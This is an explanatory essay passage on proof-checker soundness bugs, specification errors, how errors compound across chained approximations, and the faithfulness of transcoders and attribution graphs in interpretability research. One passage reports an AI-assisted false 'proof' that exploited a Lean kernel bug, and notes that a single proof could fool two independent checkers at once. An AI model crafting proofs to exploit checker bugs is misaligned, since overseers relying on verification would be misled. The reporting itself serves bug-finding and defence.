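Proof checkers are programs too, and their components can also be inconsistent with each other. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean between the logical definition of how to extract part of a string and the compiled code that does the same job faster. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, but the same method would also have proved a false statement.

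The proof used an option that accepts the output of compiled code as an extra axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the definition, and that joining premise failed. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's July 2026 release notes (Lean 2026) described one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of "false". According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar's invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, exposed the bug. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

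One safeguard is to run a second, independently written checker. Many Lean users rely on nanoda, which did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers protect well against accidents, because an ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but less well against someone searching for a proof that both will accept.

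Researchers can also verify the tools themselves. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026) notes that people have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler, and presents versions proved correct for a subset of the language. This reduces how much of the software people have to trust without proof, but they must still trust the system that checked the proofs.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

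Even a perfect checker establishes only that a program meets its formal specification, not that the specification expresses what people wanted. In the rule for running one function after another, that second claim is the last premise, Q₂ ⇒ Q, when Q is an intention nobody has written down. No program can prove the premise in that case, so people have to judge it.

One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in a sample program for Chapar. The program stores a photo and then a post announcing it. An assertion was meant to check that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. By mistake, it checked that the post was not empty, and it ran only when the post contained the word "Uploaded", so it could never fail.

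The other case is less clear-cut. IronFleet's server removes duplicate requests, because clients resend a request when they think a message has been lost. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the program still verified, even though a client that asks once for a counter to go up by one may then see it go up by two. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. The proof was sound whether or not this counts as a fault, but a user who relied on it for exactly-once handling would have been wrong to do so.

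Deliberately breaking a program in this way is a useful test of its specification. If the verifier still accepts the broken version, either the deleted code was unnecessary or the specification leaves something out. For example, one of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This guarantee is important, but it would still hold if the compression and decompression functions were both replaced with functions that leave the data unchanged.

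The other four vulnerabilities Kobeissi reports are in specifications and proofs. The libraries implement ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. For ML-KEM, Kobeissi reports a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the code converts data to bytes. For ML-DSA, a specification of multiplication was wrong, and other proofs took it as an axiom. Bhargavan also recalls finding errors in HACL*'s high-level specifications twice in nine years, and both times the code and the proofs had to change.

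Breen and colleagues translated 250 problems into formal specifications for a test of AI-written code. A language model acting as reviewer flagged 14 specifications that did not properly match the original problem, and the researchers corrected these before the test. Their system then produced 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems, but only 38 passed the original competition's tests. The other 89 gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, partly because the specifications did not require efficiency and partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow.

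### Why the cache protocol's parts fit

*Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* shows what it takes for separate proofs to work well. As the previous section described, it divides the MSI protocol into MI and SI. In MSI, each cache holds a piece of data in one of three states. A cache in state M (modified) may read and change the data, one in S (shared) may only read it, and one in I (invalid) may do neither. If one cache is in M, every other cache must be in I, since otherwise it could read an outdated value.

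A central directory, called the parent, enforces this. Suppose one cache is in M and another requests to read the same data. The parent sends the first cache a request to give up its copy. It lets the second cache move to S only after the first cache confirms and sends back the latest value.

The usual way to prove that this works is to reason about several caches at once. For example, permission for S must never be on its way from the parent to one cache while permission for M is on its way to another. Proving this requires a further statement about what the parent has recorded, which in turn requires one about confirmations still in transit, and so on. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024), which deals with a different protocol, uses an invariant of around 800 parts and takes more than 1,000 lines to prove that a single rule preserves it.

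The 2026 proof deals with one cache at a time. It shows, for instance, that whenever permission for M is on its way to a cache, the parent has recorded that cache as being in M. The parent keeps the records for all the caches and will not grant S while any cache is recorded as being in M. If two caches held conflicting permissions, the parent's records would conflict too, which its rules prevent, so the proof does not have to compare the caches directly.

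The researchers designed much of this fit. They gave the invariants for MI and SI the same form, so the invariant for MSI is a simple combination of the two and fits on half a page. All the caches follow the same rules, so an argument about one applies to all of them. DafnyCOMP's programs, by contrast, join functions that people wrote for unrelated puzzles, and the model has to find contracts that connect them afterwards.

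The global claim is also easy to understand, which makes a proof of the wrong statement less likely. The claim is that any sequence of reads and writes the caches produce could also have come from a single memory with no caches. However, the proof covers only a Lean model of the protocol. The researchers translated that model into a hardware design by hand and checked the result with randomised tests.

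## How small errors grow when approximate parts are chained

A program verifier either accepts or rejects a step, but many other local checks are less conclusive. A reviewer may be 99% sure of a step in an argument, and a transcoder only approximates an MLP. How well such checks support the whole depends on how the remaining errors combine.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If nobody knows how the errors depend on one another, that chance could be anything from 0 to 99%. To see why, imagine 100 such arguments with 100 wrong steps among them. If each argument contains one wrong step, in a different place each time, no argument is entirely right. If all the wrong steps fall in the same argument, the other 99 have no errors.

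The lower limit comes from the union bound. Score an argument 1 if it contains at least one wrong step and 0 if it contains none. This score is never larger than the number of wrong steps. Averaged over everything that might happen, the score becomes the probability that some step is wrong, and the number of wrong steps becomes the sum of the separate error probabilities:

P(at least one step is wrong) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

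With 100 steps and a 1% chance of error in each, the error probabilities add up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a 0.01% chance in each, it guarantees that all the steps are right with probability at least 99%. Assuming the errors are independent would barely improve that guarantee. It would also barely improve the guarantee for the seven-part cyber risk argument described earlier, where 99.3% confidence in each part gives at least 95.1% confidence in the whole, however the errors are related. If a claim in debate needs all of a million subclaims to be true, guaranteeing 95% confidence in this way allows each subclaim an average error probability of only one in 20 million.

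The 37% figure holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as 99% is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, because the chance that every step is right is the product of these conditional chances. A reviewer who takes the earlier steps as given is estimating this kind of chance, whereas someone who samples steps from many arguments, including ones that have already gone wrong, is estimating how often steps are right overall.

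A version of the union bound applies to any valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines a statement's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability, and credits Patrick Suppes with proving that a conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty equals this sum for some assignment of probabilities.

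A conclusion's maximum uncertainty can be lower than the sum of its premises' uncertainties when it doesn't need every premise. In the encyclopedia's example, the premises p, q, r and s have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11, and the conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The conclusion doesn't depend on s, and it needs only one of q and r. The chance that q and r are both false is at most 2/11, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 1/11 + 2/11, or 3/11. If q and r failed independently, the chance that both were false would be only 4/121. A second line of support therefore helps much more when it fails for different reasons from the first.

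### Believing each claim but not all of them together

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. The author's research supports each statement and experience supports the preface, but they cannot all be true. Makinson's example is a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics by R. L. Wilder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

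Makinson tentatively answers that a set of beliefs can fail to be rational even though each belief in it is rational. On this view, the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, and it is a mistake to infer that the set is too. Makinson accepts the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set.

Henry Kyburg had already proposed a more permissive answer in 1961, using a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. If 99% probability is enough for belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. Combining these beliefs would produce a contradiction. Kyburg avoided it by rejecting the principle that anyone who rationally believes two claims may also rationally believe that both are true. Silva gives a simple reason to reject this principle in *The Lockean Thesis*.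 Twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have only about a 28% chance of all being true.

Holding inconsistent beliefs can even be the best policy. *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, by Clarke, recounts a game devised by Richard Foley with ten cups, nine of which hide a pea. A player wins a dollar for each correct guess and loses a dollar for each wrong one. The best strategy is to guess "pea" for every cup, which earns eight dollars even though one guess is certain to be wrong.

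The main objection is that tolerating inconsistency seems to weaken all deductive arguments. If people may believe the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, it is unclear why any such argument should persuade them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg could appeal to scale, since an inconsistency among three claims is much harder to accept than one spread over a thousand. The union bound supports this. If three premises each have a probability of 99%, a conclusion that follows from them must have a probability of at least 97%, but with a thousand such premises the bound sets no minimum above zero.

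Others deny that the author is inconsistent. Simon Evnine and Sherrilyn Roush read the preface as a statement about the author's beliefs, not about the book's subject. Clarke objects that an author with a complete list of the book's claims could easily derive the contradiction from such a statement. Clarke thinks instead that the context changes, because historians are considering the possibility of unnoticed mistakes in the preface but not when they make claims about the past. It would be unfair to tell a historian "you've effectively claimed that you've made no errors", and Clarke takes this as evidence that the historian never claimed it. Another proposal is that someone who publishes many statements asserts only that the vast majority of them are true.

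These replies differ on what belief is, but none of them justifies confidence that a long book has no errors. For someone relying on the book, the number of claims a conclusion needs matters more. If a book has 1,000 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, a conclusion that follows from five of them is at least 99.5% likely. If the conclusion needs all 1,000, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

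### When errors have a size

The imitation of a network layer is rarely exactly right, so the useful question is how far off it is and what the later layers do to the difference. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the original layers and g₁, …, gₙ their imitations. Both networks start from the same input. After layer i, the original has activation xᵢ, the imitation has yᵢ, and dᵢ is the distance between them. The derivation needs two assumptions:

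- For the activations it receives, each imitation gᵢ gives a result within e of what fᵢ would give.
- Each original layer stretches differences by at most L, which means that its outputs for two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. Mathematicians call the smallest such L the layer's Lipschitz constant.

The distance from gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) to fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) is no longer than a detour through fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), so

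dᵢ ≤ |gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)| + |fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)| ≤ e + L·dᵢ₋₁

Each layer thus multiplies the error it receives by at most L and adds at most e of its own. Since d₀ = 0, the error is at most e after one layer, e + Le after two, and in general

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the last formula divides by zero, but the sum is ne. The table gives the bound for a local error of 0.01.

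| Stretching per layer | 6 layers | 18 layers | 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| L = 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.099 | 1.28 | 35.4 |

The local check is equally good in all three rows, but the total error depends on L. At L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1, however many layers there are. At L = 1.2 it can pass 1 within 18 layers, which makes the bound useless if the activations have a typical size of about 1.

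Swapping in the imitations one at a time gives the same bound. Each swap changes one layer's output by at most e, and the remaining layers then stretch that change. *Replacement Learning* (2026) uses this argument to bound the error from replacing some of a network's blocks, and finds that the total grows only in proportion to the number of replacements if the later blocks do not expand differences. If they do, early errors matter most. At L = 1.2, the first of 18 layers can contribute about 0.22, while the last contributes at most 0.01. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) similarly finds that when some neurons send wrong values, the worst-case effect grows exponentially with the number of layers that follow.

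In a transformer, each MLP adds its result to the residual stream, so if the MLP stretches differences by at most M, the sum stretches them by at most 1 + M. This is the easiest estimate of L, and it is always at least 1. It can be far too pessimistic. For example, an MLP that always subtracts half of the stream has M = 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.5, although the sum halves every difference. Cross-layer transcoders need a more complicated version of the bound, because an error in one feature can enter several later layers directly.

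### Which inputs the local check has to cover

The derivation compares gᵢ with fᵢ at yᵢ₋₁, an activation that earlier imitations have already altered. Researchers usually test a transcoder on activations from the original model instead. They can still get a bound by taking the detour through gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁):

dᵢ ≤ |gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)| + |gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)|

The second term now involves only the original's activations, but the first depends on how much the imitation stretches differences. So checking locally on the original's activations is enough if the imitations satisfy the stretching bound, but the check must cover the altered activations if only the original layers satisfy it.

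An imitation layer's error on the original's activations, combined with how much the original layer amplifies differences in its input, does not bound the final error. Suppose the original's second layer returns its input unchanged and never receives anything above 1. Its imitation does the same for inputs up to 1 but returns 1,000 for anything larger. The imitation makes no error on the original's activations, and the original layer does not amplify differences. But if the imitation of the first layer produces 1.01 where the original produces 1, the final result is 1,000 instead of 1.

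Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues (2019), in *Divide and Conquer*, prove a bound of this kind for quantized networks, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. They allow each layer its own error and stretching factor, but their bound is three times as large as the one above. They compare the layers on the original network's activations, so they need a limit on how much the quantized layers stretch differences, which they have to infer from the original layers. If a quantized layer g is always within e of the original layer f, it can place two outputs up to 2e further apart than f does. Adding the local error of e gives 3e. Since they assume the local error is small for every input, they could have avoided the extra factor by using the first detour.

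Elthakeb and colleagues estimate a layer's stretching from the largest ratio they observe between pairs of inputs. This is reasonable but not a guarantee, because the layer may stretch an untested pair more. An average local error has a similar weakness, since an average of 0.01 can come from an error of 1 on one input in a hundred and no error on the rest.

If the error entering a layer is at most r, the altered activation lies within r of the original, so the check and the stretching bound need to hold only in that neighbourhood, not for every input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) applies this idea to layers that set negative values to zero. It starts with a limit on the change in the input, calculates how far the first layer can stretch changes of that size, and uses the result as the limit for the next layer. If a value is −3 and its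 error is at most 0.5, the layer outputs zero with or without the error, so the error disappears. Certified bounds for interpretations, which a later section covers, also have to establish such limits.

### When matching every component recovers the whole

Gauderis and colleagues make a local check part of their definition of a good explanation. They call an interpretation compositionally faithful if its description of each component contains enough detail to reconstruct what that component does. This rules out describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is true but too vague to rebuild it from. In practice they allow a tolerance ε, so the difference d(f, f*) between each component f and its reconstruction f* must be at most ε.

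They then write that reconstructing the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is correct if ε is zero. The first reconstruction then passes on exactly what the original component would have, so the second receives the right input, and so on to the end. How much the components amplify differences between inputs doesn't matter, and the reconstructions need to be exact only on activations that the original produces.

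If the tolerance ε is positive, the claim also needs a bound L on how much each component can amplify an error in its input, and the definition does not include one. If L is 1.2, a chain of eighteen components, each faithful to within 0.01, could produce an output that is off by 1.28. To guarantee a total error below 0.1 for that chain, ε would have to be less than 0.0008.

The paper distinguishes the two kinds of tolerance when it compares interpretability methods. It lists transcoders among the methods that match each component, and attribution graphs (graphs of how features influence one another) among those that need to match only the whole. It also notes that matching only the whole is not enough to explain the parts, because the original's components need not correspond to anything in the explanation.

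The warning from Gauderis and colleagues about dividing a model in the wrong places applies even when the description of each component contains no error. In their example, a small network takes 64 numbers and scores a picture for two animals and two colours. In one division, a shared component feeds both the component that scores animals and the one that scores colours. In another, the colour component reads only its own inputs. The two versions compute the same function, but only the second shows that the colour scores do not depend on the inputs used for animals. Someone could describe every component of the first version exactly without discovering this.

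To fix this, they prefer the division with the shortest description, as long as it stays within the tolerance. They estimate that the second version takes 1,744 bits and the first 1,824. They acknowledge that a shorter description is not always easier for a person to understand.

### Errors that cancel or shrink

The layer-error bound describes the worst case, in which every layer makes the largest allowed error and every later layer stretches it as much as possible. Real errors often partly cancel. If 18 errors of 0.01 point in independent random directions and later layers pass them on unchanged, the typical total is about 0.042 (0.01 × √18), compared with a worst case of 0.18.

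Stretching also depends on direction. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has L = 2, so the bound allows the pair to multiply an error by 4, but together they leave every difference unchanged. Treating the two layers as one component gives the correct factor of 1. The choice of components therefore affects the error bound as well as how informative the explanation is.

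In a network with many dimensions, usually only a small part of a random error lies in the few directions that a layer stretches. If a layer doubles differences in one of 1,000 directions and halves them in all the others, its L is 2, but it typically shrinks a random error to about half its size. If later layers do the same along the same directions, the part of the error in the doubled direction keeps growing while the rest fades. After five such layers the error is back to about its original size, and it then nearly doubles with each layer.

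The errors of trained imitations may not be random either. If every transcoder in a model misses the same rare concept, their errors on text about that concept may all push in the same direction. We can only learn which effect dominates in a real language model by measuring it, and the next section describes some measurements.

A choice between fixed options can remove small errors. If a language model always picks the next token with the highest score, and an imitation gets no score wrong by more than 0.18, both will pick the same token whenever the model's leading token is more than 0.36 ahead. Elthakeb and colleagues use a similar margin for networks that classify images. With a smaller lead, the imitation may pick a different token, which may change all the text that follows. For a chain of such choices, the average size of the errors matters less than how often one is large enough to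 change a choice, so the arithmetic of the 100-step argument applies again.

Layers that shrink errors also make them harder to detect from the output. At L = 0.9, an error of 0.5 in the first of 18 layers contributes at most about 0.083 to the error in the final output. The imitation can therefore match the original's output fairly closely even when its first layer is badly wrong, so anyone who wants to know what that layer computes has to check it directly.

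## Attribution graphs: accurate one layer on, less so many layers on

Work on attribution graphs has produced some of the most detailed measurements of how errors build up in a language model. An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letters of those words, which lead to features that promote "DAG". Each arrow in the graph represents a small claim about cause and effect, and the whole graph represents the claim that the model itself produced the token by these steps.

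### From transcoders to a graph

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, so each can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the feature activations at each layer, the reconstructed MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

where W₁ₙ contains what the features of layer 1 write to layer n, and so on. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₙ and the real MLP output, added up over all layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%.

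Because the replacement model is inexact, the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The local replacement model reuses these patterns instead of computing its own.
- The normalisation factors. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it, and the local replacement model always divides by the recorded values.
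- The difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. The local replacement model adds this difference back as a constant, called an error node.

With attention and normalisation fixed, whatever one feature writes reaches later features only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore easy to calculate:

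edge weight = (activation of s) × w

Here w measures how strongly the signal that s writes matches what t reads, summed over every route that does not pass through another feature. If the "Digital" feature has an activation of 5 and w is 0.4, the edge has a weight of 5 × 0.4 = 2. Apart from a constant, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

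Most effects pass through several features, so the researchers also calculate each node's influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled edges along each path and add up the results for all paths. If M is the table of scaled edges, the influences are

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M covers paths with one step, M² those with two, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output receives 3 from a feature B and 1 from an error node, while B receives 4 from a word in the prompt and 1 from another error node. B then supplies 75% of the output's input, and the word supplies 80% of B's. The influence of the word on the output is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the other 0.4 comes from error nodes.

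The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and edges. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The influence calculation ignores signs, so two strong paths that cancel each other still count as a large influence.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because the word followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases where attention performs the important part of the computation.

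### Exact agreement by construction

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly, however bad the transcoder is. This is because error nodes add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong. If an MLP outputs 7 and the transcoder gives 5, the error node is 2. If the transcoder gives −100, the error node is 107, and the total is still 7. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

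The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose a new input raises the MLP's output from 7 to 9 but raises the transcoder's only from 5 to 5.5. The error node stays at 2, so the local replacement model gives 7.5 and captures only a quarter of the change. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the original model and the local replacement model respond. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

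Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built local replacement models for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from noise in four steps. They replaced one step at a time and measured the cosine similarity of the final images in the compressed form the system works with. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaged over 512 prompts, it ranged from 0.985 when they replaced the first step to 1.000 when they replaced the last. They attribute the small shortfall to rounding errors, which later steps amplify. This shows that their software works as intended, but not that the transcoders have found the right mechanism.

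### What happens when something changes

The simplest real test is to remove the corrections. Without them, as described earlier, the best full replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still quotes this figure but describes it as a share of prompts from a standard text collection, although the test left out the easy ones. The test is also demanding because one error anywhere in the computation can change the answer.

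Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They removed the feature's contribution over a short span, from the layer where it reads to two layers later, while holding the MLP outputs in that span fixed and letting the remaining layers run normally. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of features in the same order.

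This is good evidence that the graphs pick out important connections, but some of the agreement is to be expected. With attention fixed, an edge between two features and an experiment on them both measure nearly the same thing, which is how well what the first writes matches what the second reads. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that agreement on direct effects is guaranteed within the span that the experimenters hold fixed. Indirect effects are more informative. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but whether C also weakens depends on the original model. That model may even compensate for the suppressed feature, as the next section discusses.

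In the third test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in the original model and in the local replacement model. They altered a feature, pushed the stream in the direction that a feature reads, or pushed it in a random direction. At each later layer, they measured how the activations had shifted from their usual values in each model and compared the two shifts. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

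These two figures are consistent. If two movements have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length, so the gap between them is about 63% as long as either movement. Predicting no movement at all would give an error of 1. The local replacement model does much better than that, but the match is loose even after one layer.

The discrepancies compound over further layers. The two movements diverge gradually in direction, but their sizes can become very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause this. If a change doubles the size of the stream, the original model divides by about twice as much before the next layer, which limits later effects. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the recorded value. In terms of the layer-error bound, holding the factors fixed removes a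 restraint on the stretching per layer.

Two details make the result less reassuring. The researchers also fixed the attention patterns in the original model during this test, so the test could not detect errors that arise when a change makes the model attend to different tokens. The larger transcoders did better on the local check, reconstructing activations, but did worse on the global one, slightly for the direction of the response and clearly for its size.

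Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but for the largest transcoders it then grew slightly faster over several layers. Testing only the next layer would therefore favor per-layer transcoders, even though cross-layer ones might be better for studying distant effects. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders may benefit from shorter paths, since errors then accumulate over fewer steps. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. However, a shorter path may leave out steps that the original model takes, as a later section explains.

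### Why the case studies still worked

These results seem hard to reconcile with the many published cases in which interventions had the effects the graphs predicted. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They intervened in the original model and looked at its final answer, so the error nodes cannot explain this success.

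Ameisen and colleagues explain that such checks are coarse. They usually changed a whole group of related features and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set them to negative multiples of their usual values. A graph can pass such checks even if it is wrong about the size of most effects, or about many individual features.

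In their arithmetic example, Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and the graph has one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and left the tens digit alone. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, but the model answered 91. Both answers kept the tens digit, as the division into two sets of paths predicts, but the more specific explanation predicted the last digit correctly only once.

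The published cases are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In some of the failures, error nodes obscure what the model is doing. For example, the model refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

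A harder question is whether a graph is more useful than a simpler method. FLUX.1[schnell] tends to paint stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white ones. Mazur and colleagues reversed and greatly amplified the feature for red and three other features, and compared different ways of choosing those three. For each way of choosing, they generated 240 images from eight prompts about objects in unusual colours.

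| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in producing the right colour was not statistically significant, and choosing features by simple co-activation accounts for most of the improvement in colour. Features chosen using the graph did less damage to the objects, so the graph did add some useful information.

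### Two scores for the same graph

Researchers also score a graph by how much it relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts in the prompt, measured along whole paths through the graph.

In the small example above, the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is a weighted average. The output, with a weight of 1, gets 75% of its input from B, and B, with a weight of 0.75, gets 80% of its input from the word, so completeness is (0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8)/1.75, or about 0.77. Completeness is thus closer to a local check than the replacement score is. If every node in a chain of k steps gets a share c of its input from sources other than error nodes, completeness is c but the replacement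 score is cᵏ.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a prompt about how to arrange an interview. The cross-layer graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph is nearly as complete, at 0.78, but its replacement score is only 0.37. Path length could account for most of the difference in replacement scores. With the average lengths given earlier, the formula predicts scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, although those lengths come from a different prompt.

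Editing the model can also lower one score much more than the other. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built graphs before and after each edit with the same cross-layer transcoder, trained only on the unedited model. Across 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorb what the transcoder can no longer model.

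One damaged link could produce drops of this size. In a chain of five steps with no error nodes, the completeness and replacement scores are both 1. If an error node then supplies 30% of the input to the earliest step, completeness falls to 0.94 and the replacement score to 0.7, so someone who looked only at completeness would barely notice the damage.

The edits also show that exact agreement between a local replacement model and the model it replaces means little. After the edit, the local replacement model still matches the edited model and answers "Rome", even though its transcoder was trained on the unedited model, which answered "Paris". Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations for general text did not restore the replacement score.

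The replacement score measures how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through features, so even a high score would not show that the original model computes the answer in the same way. Only interventions in the original model can test that.

### Better reconstruction without better predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that reconstruction error is not a good guide to how well a whole replacement model works. Instead of using transcoders, they kept only the most active of the original MLP neurons at each layer and silenced the rest. This initially worked badly on the language model Gemma 3 4B, so they trained one linear correction for the output of each reduced MLP. The corrected model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a replacement model built from transcoders, although it still reconstructed each MLP's output considerably worse.

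They compared predictions using KL divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not predictions. They infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to lower KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct well. On 30 prompts, transcoders from one public collection had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but transcoders of another type did not.

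Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The transcoders matched the MLPs mainly through the features that resemble single neurons. In late layers, the most active neurons alone, without any trained correction, matched the MLP's responses at least as well as the whole transcoder did. This may help explain the perturbation results. A transcoder is trained to give the right output on each example, which does not ensure that its output changes correctly when the input does.

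In FLUX.1[schnell], replacing many MLPs at once did less damage than the worst case would suggest. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for images and one for text in each of 16 blocks. The final variance-normalised error was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image transcoders and between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text transcoders. When all 32 replaced their MLPs in all four steps, with no corrections, the final result had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original. The images kept their overall composition but differed in fine details.

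A cosine similarity of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39). That is only moderately worse than the worst single transcoder, so the errors did not grow explosively. This may be because the other 41 blocks of the system ran unchanged. In the pruned graphs for image features, however, interpretable features supplied only 46% of the input to be explained, and error nodes of all kinds supplied 30%. For text features, interpretable features supplied 84%.

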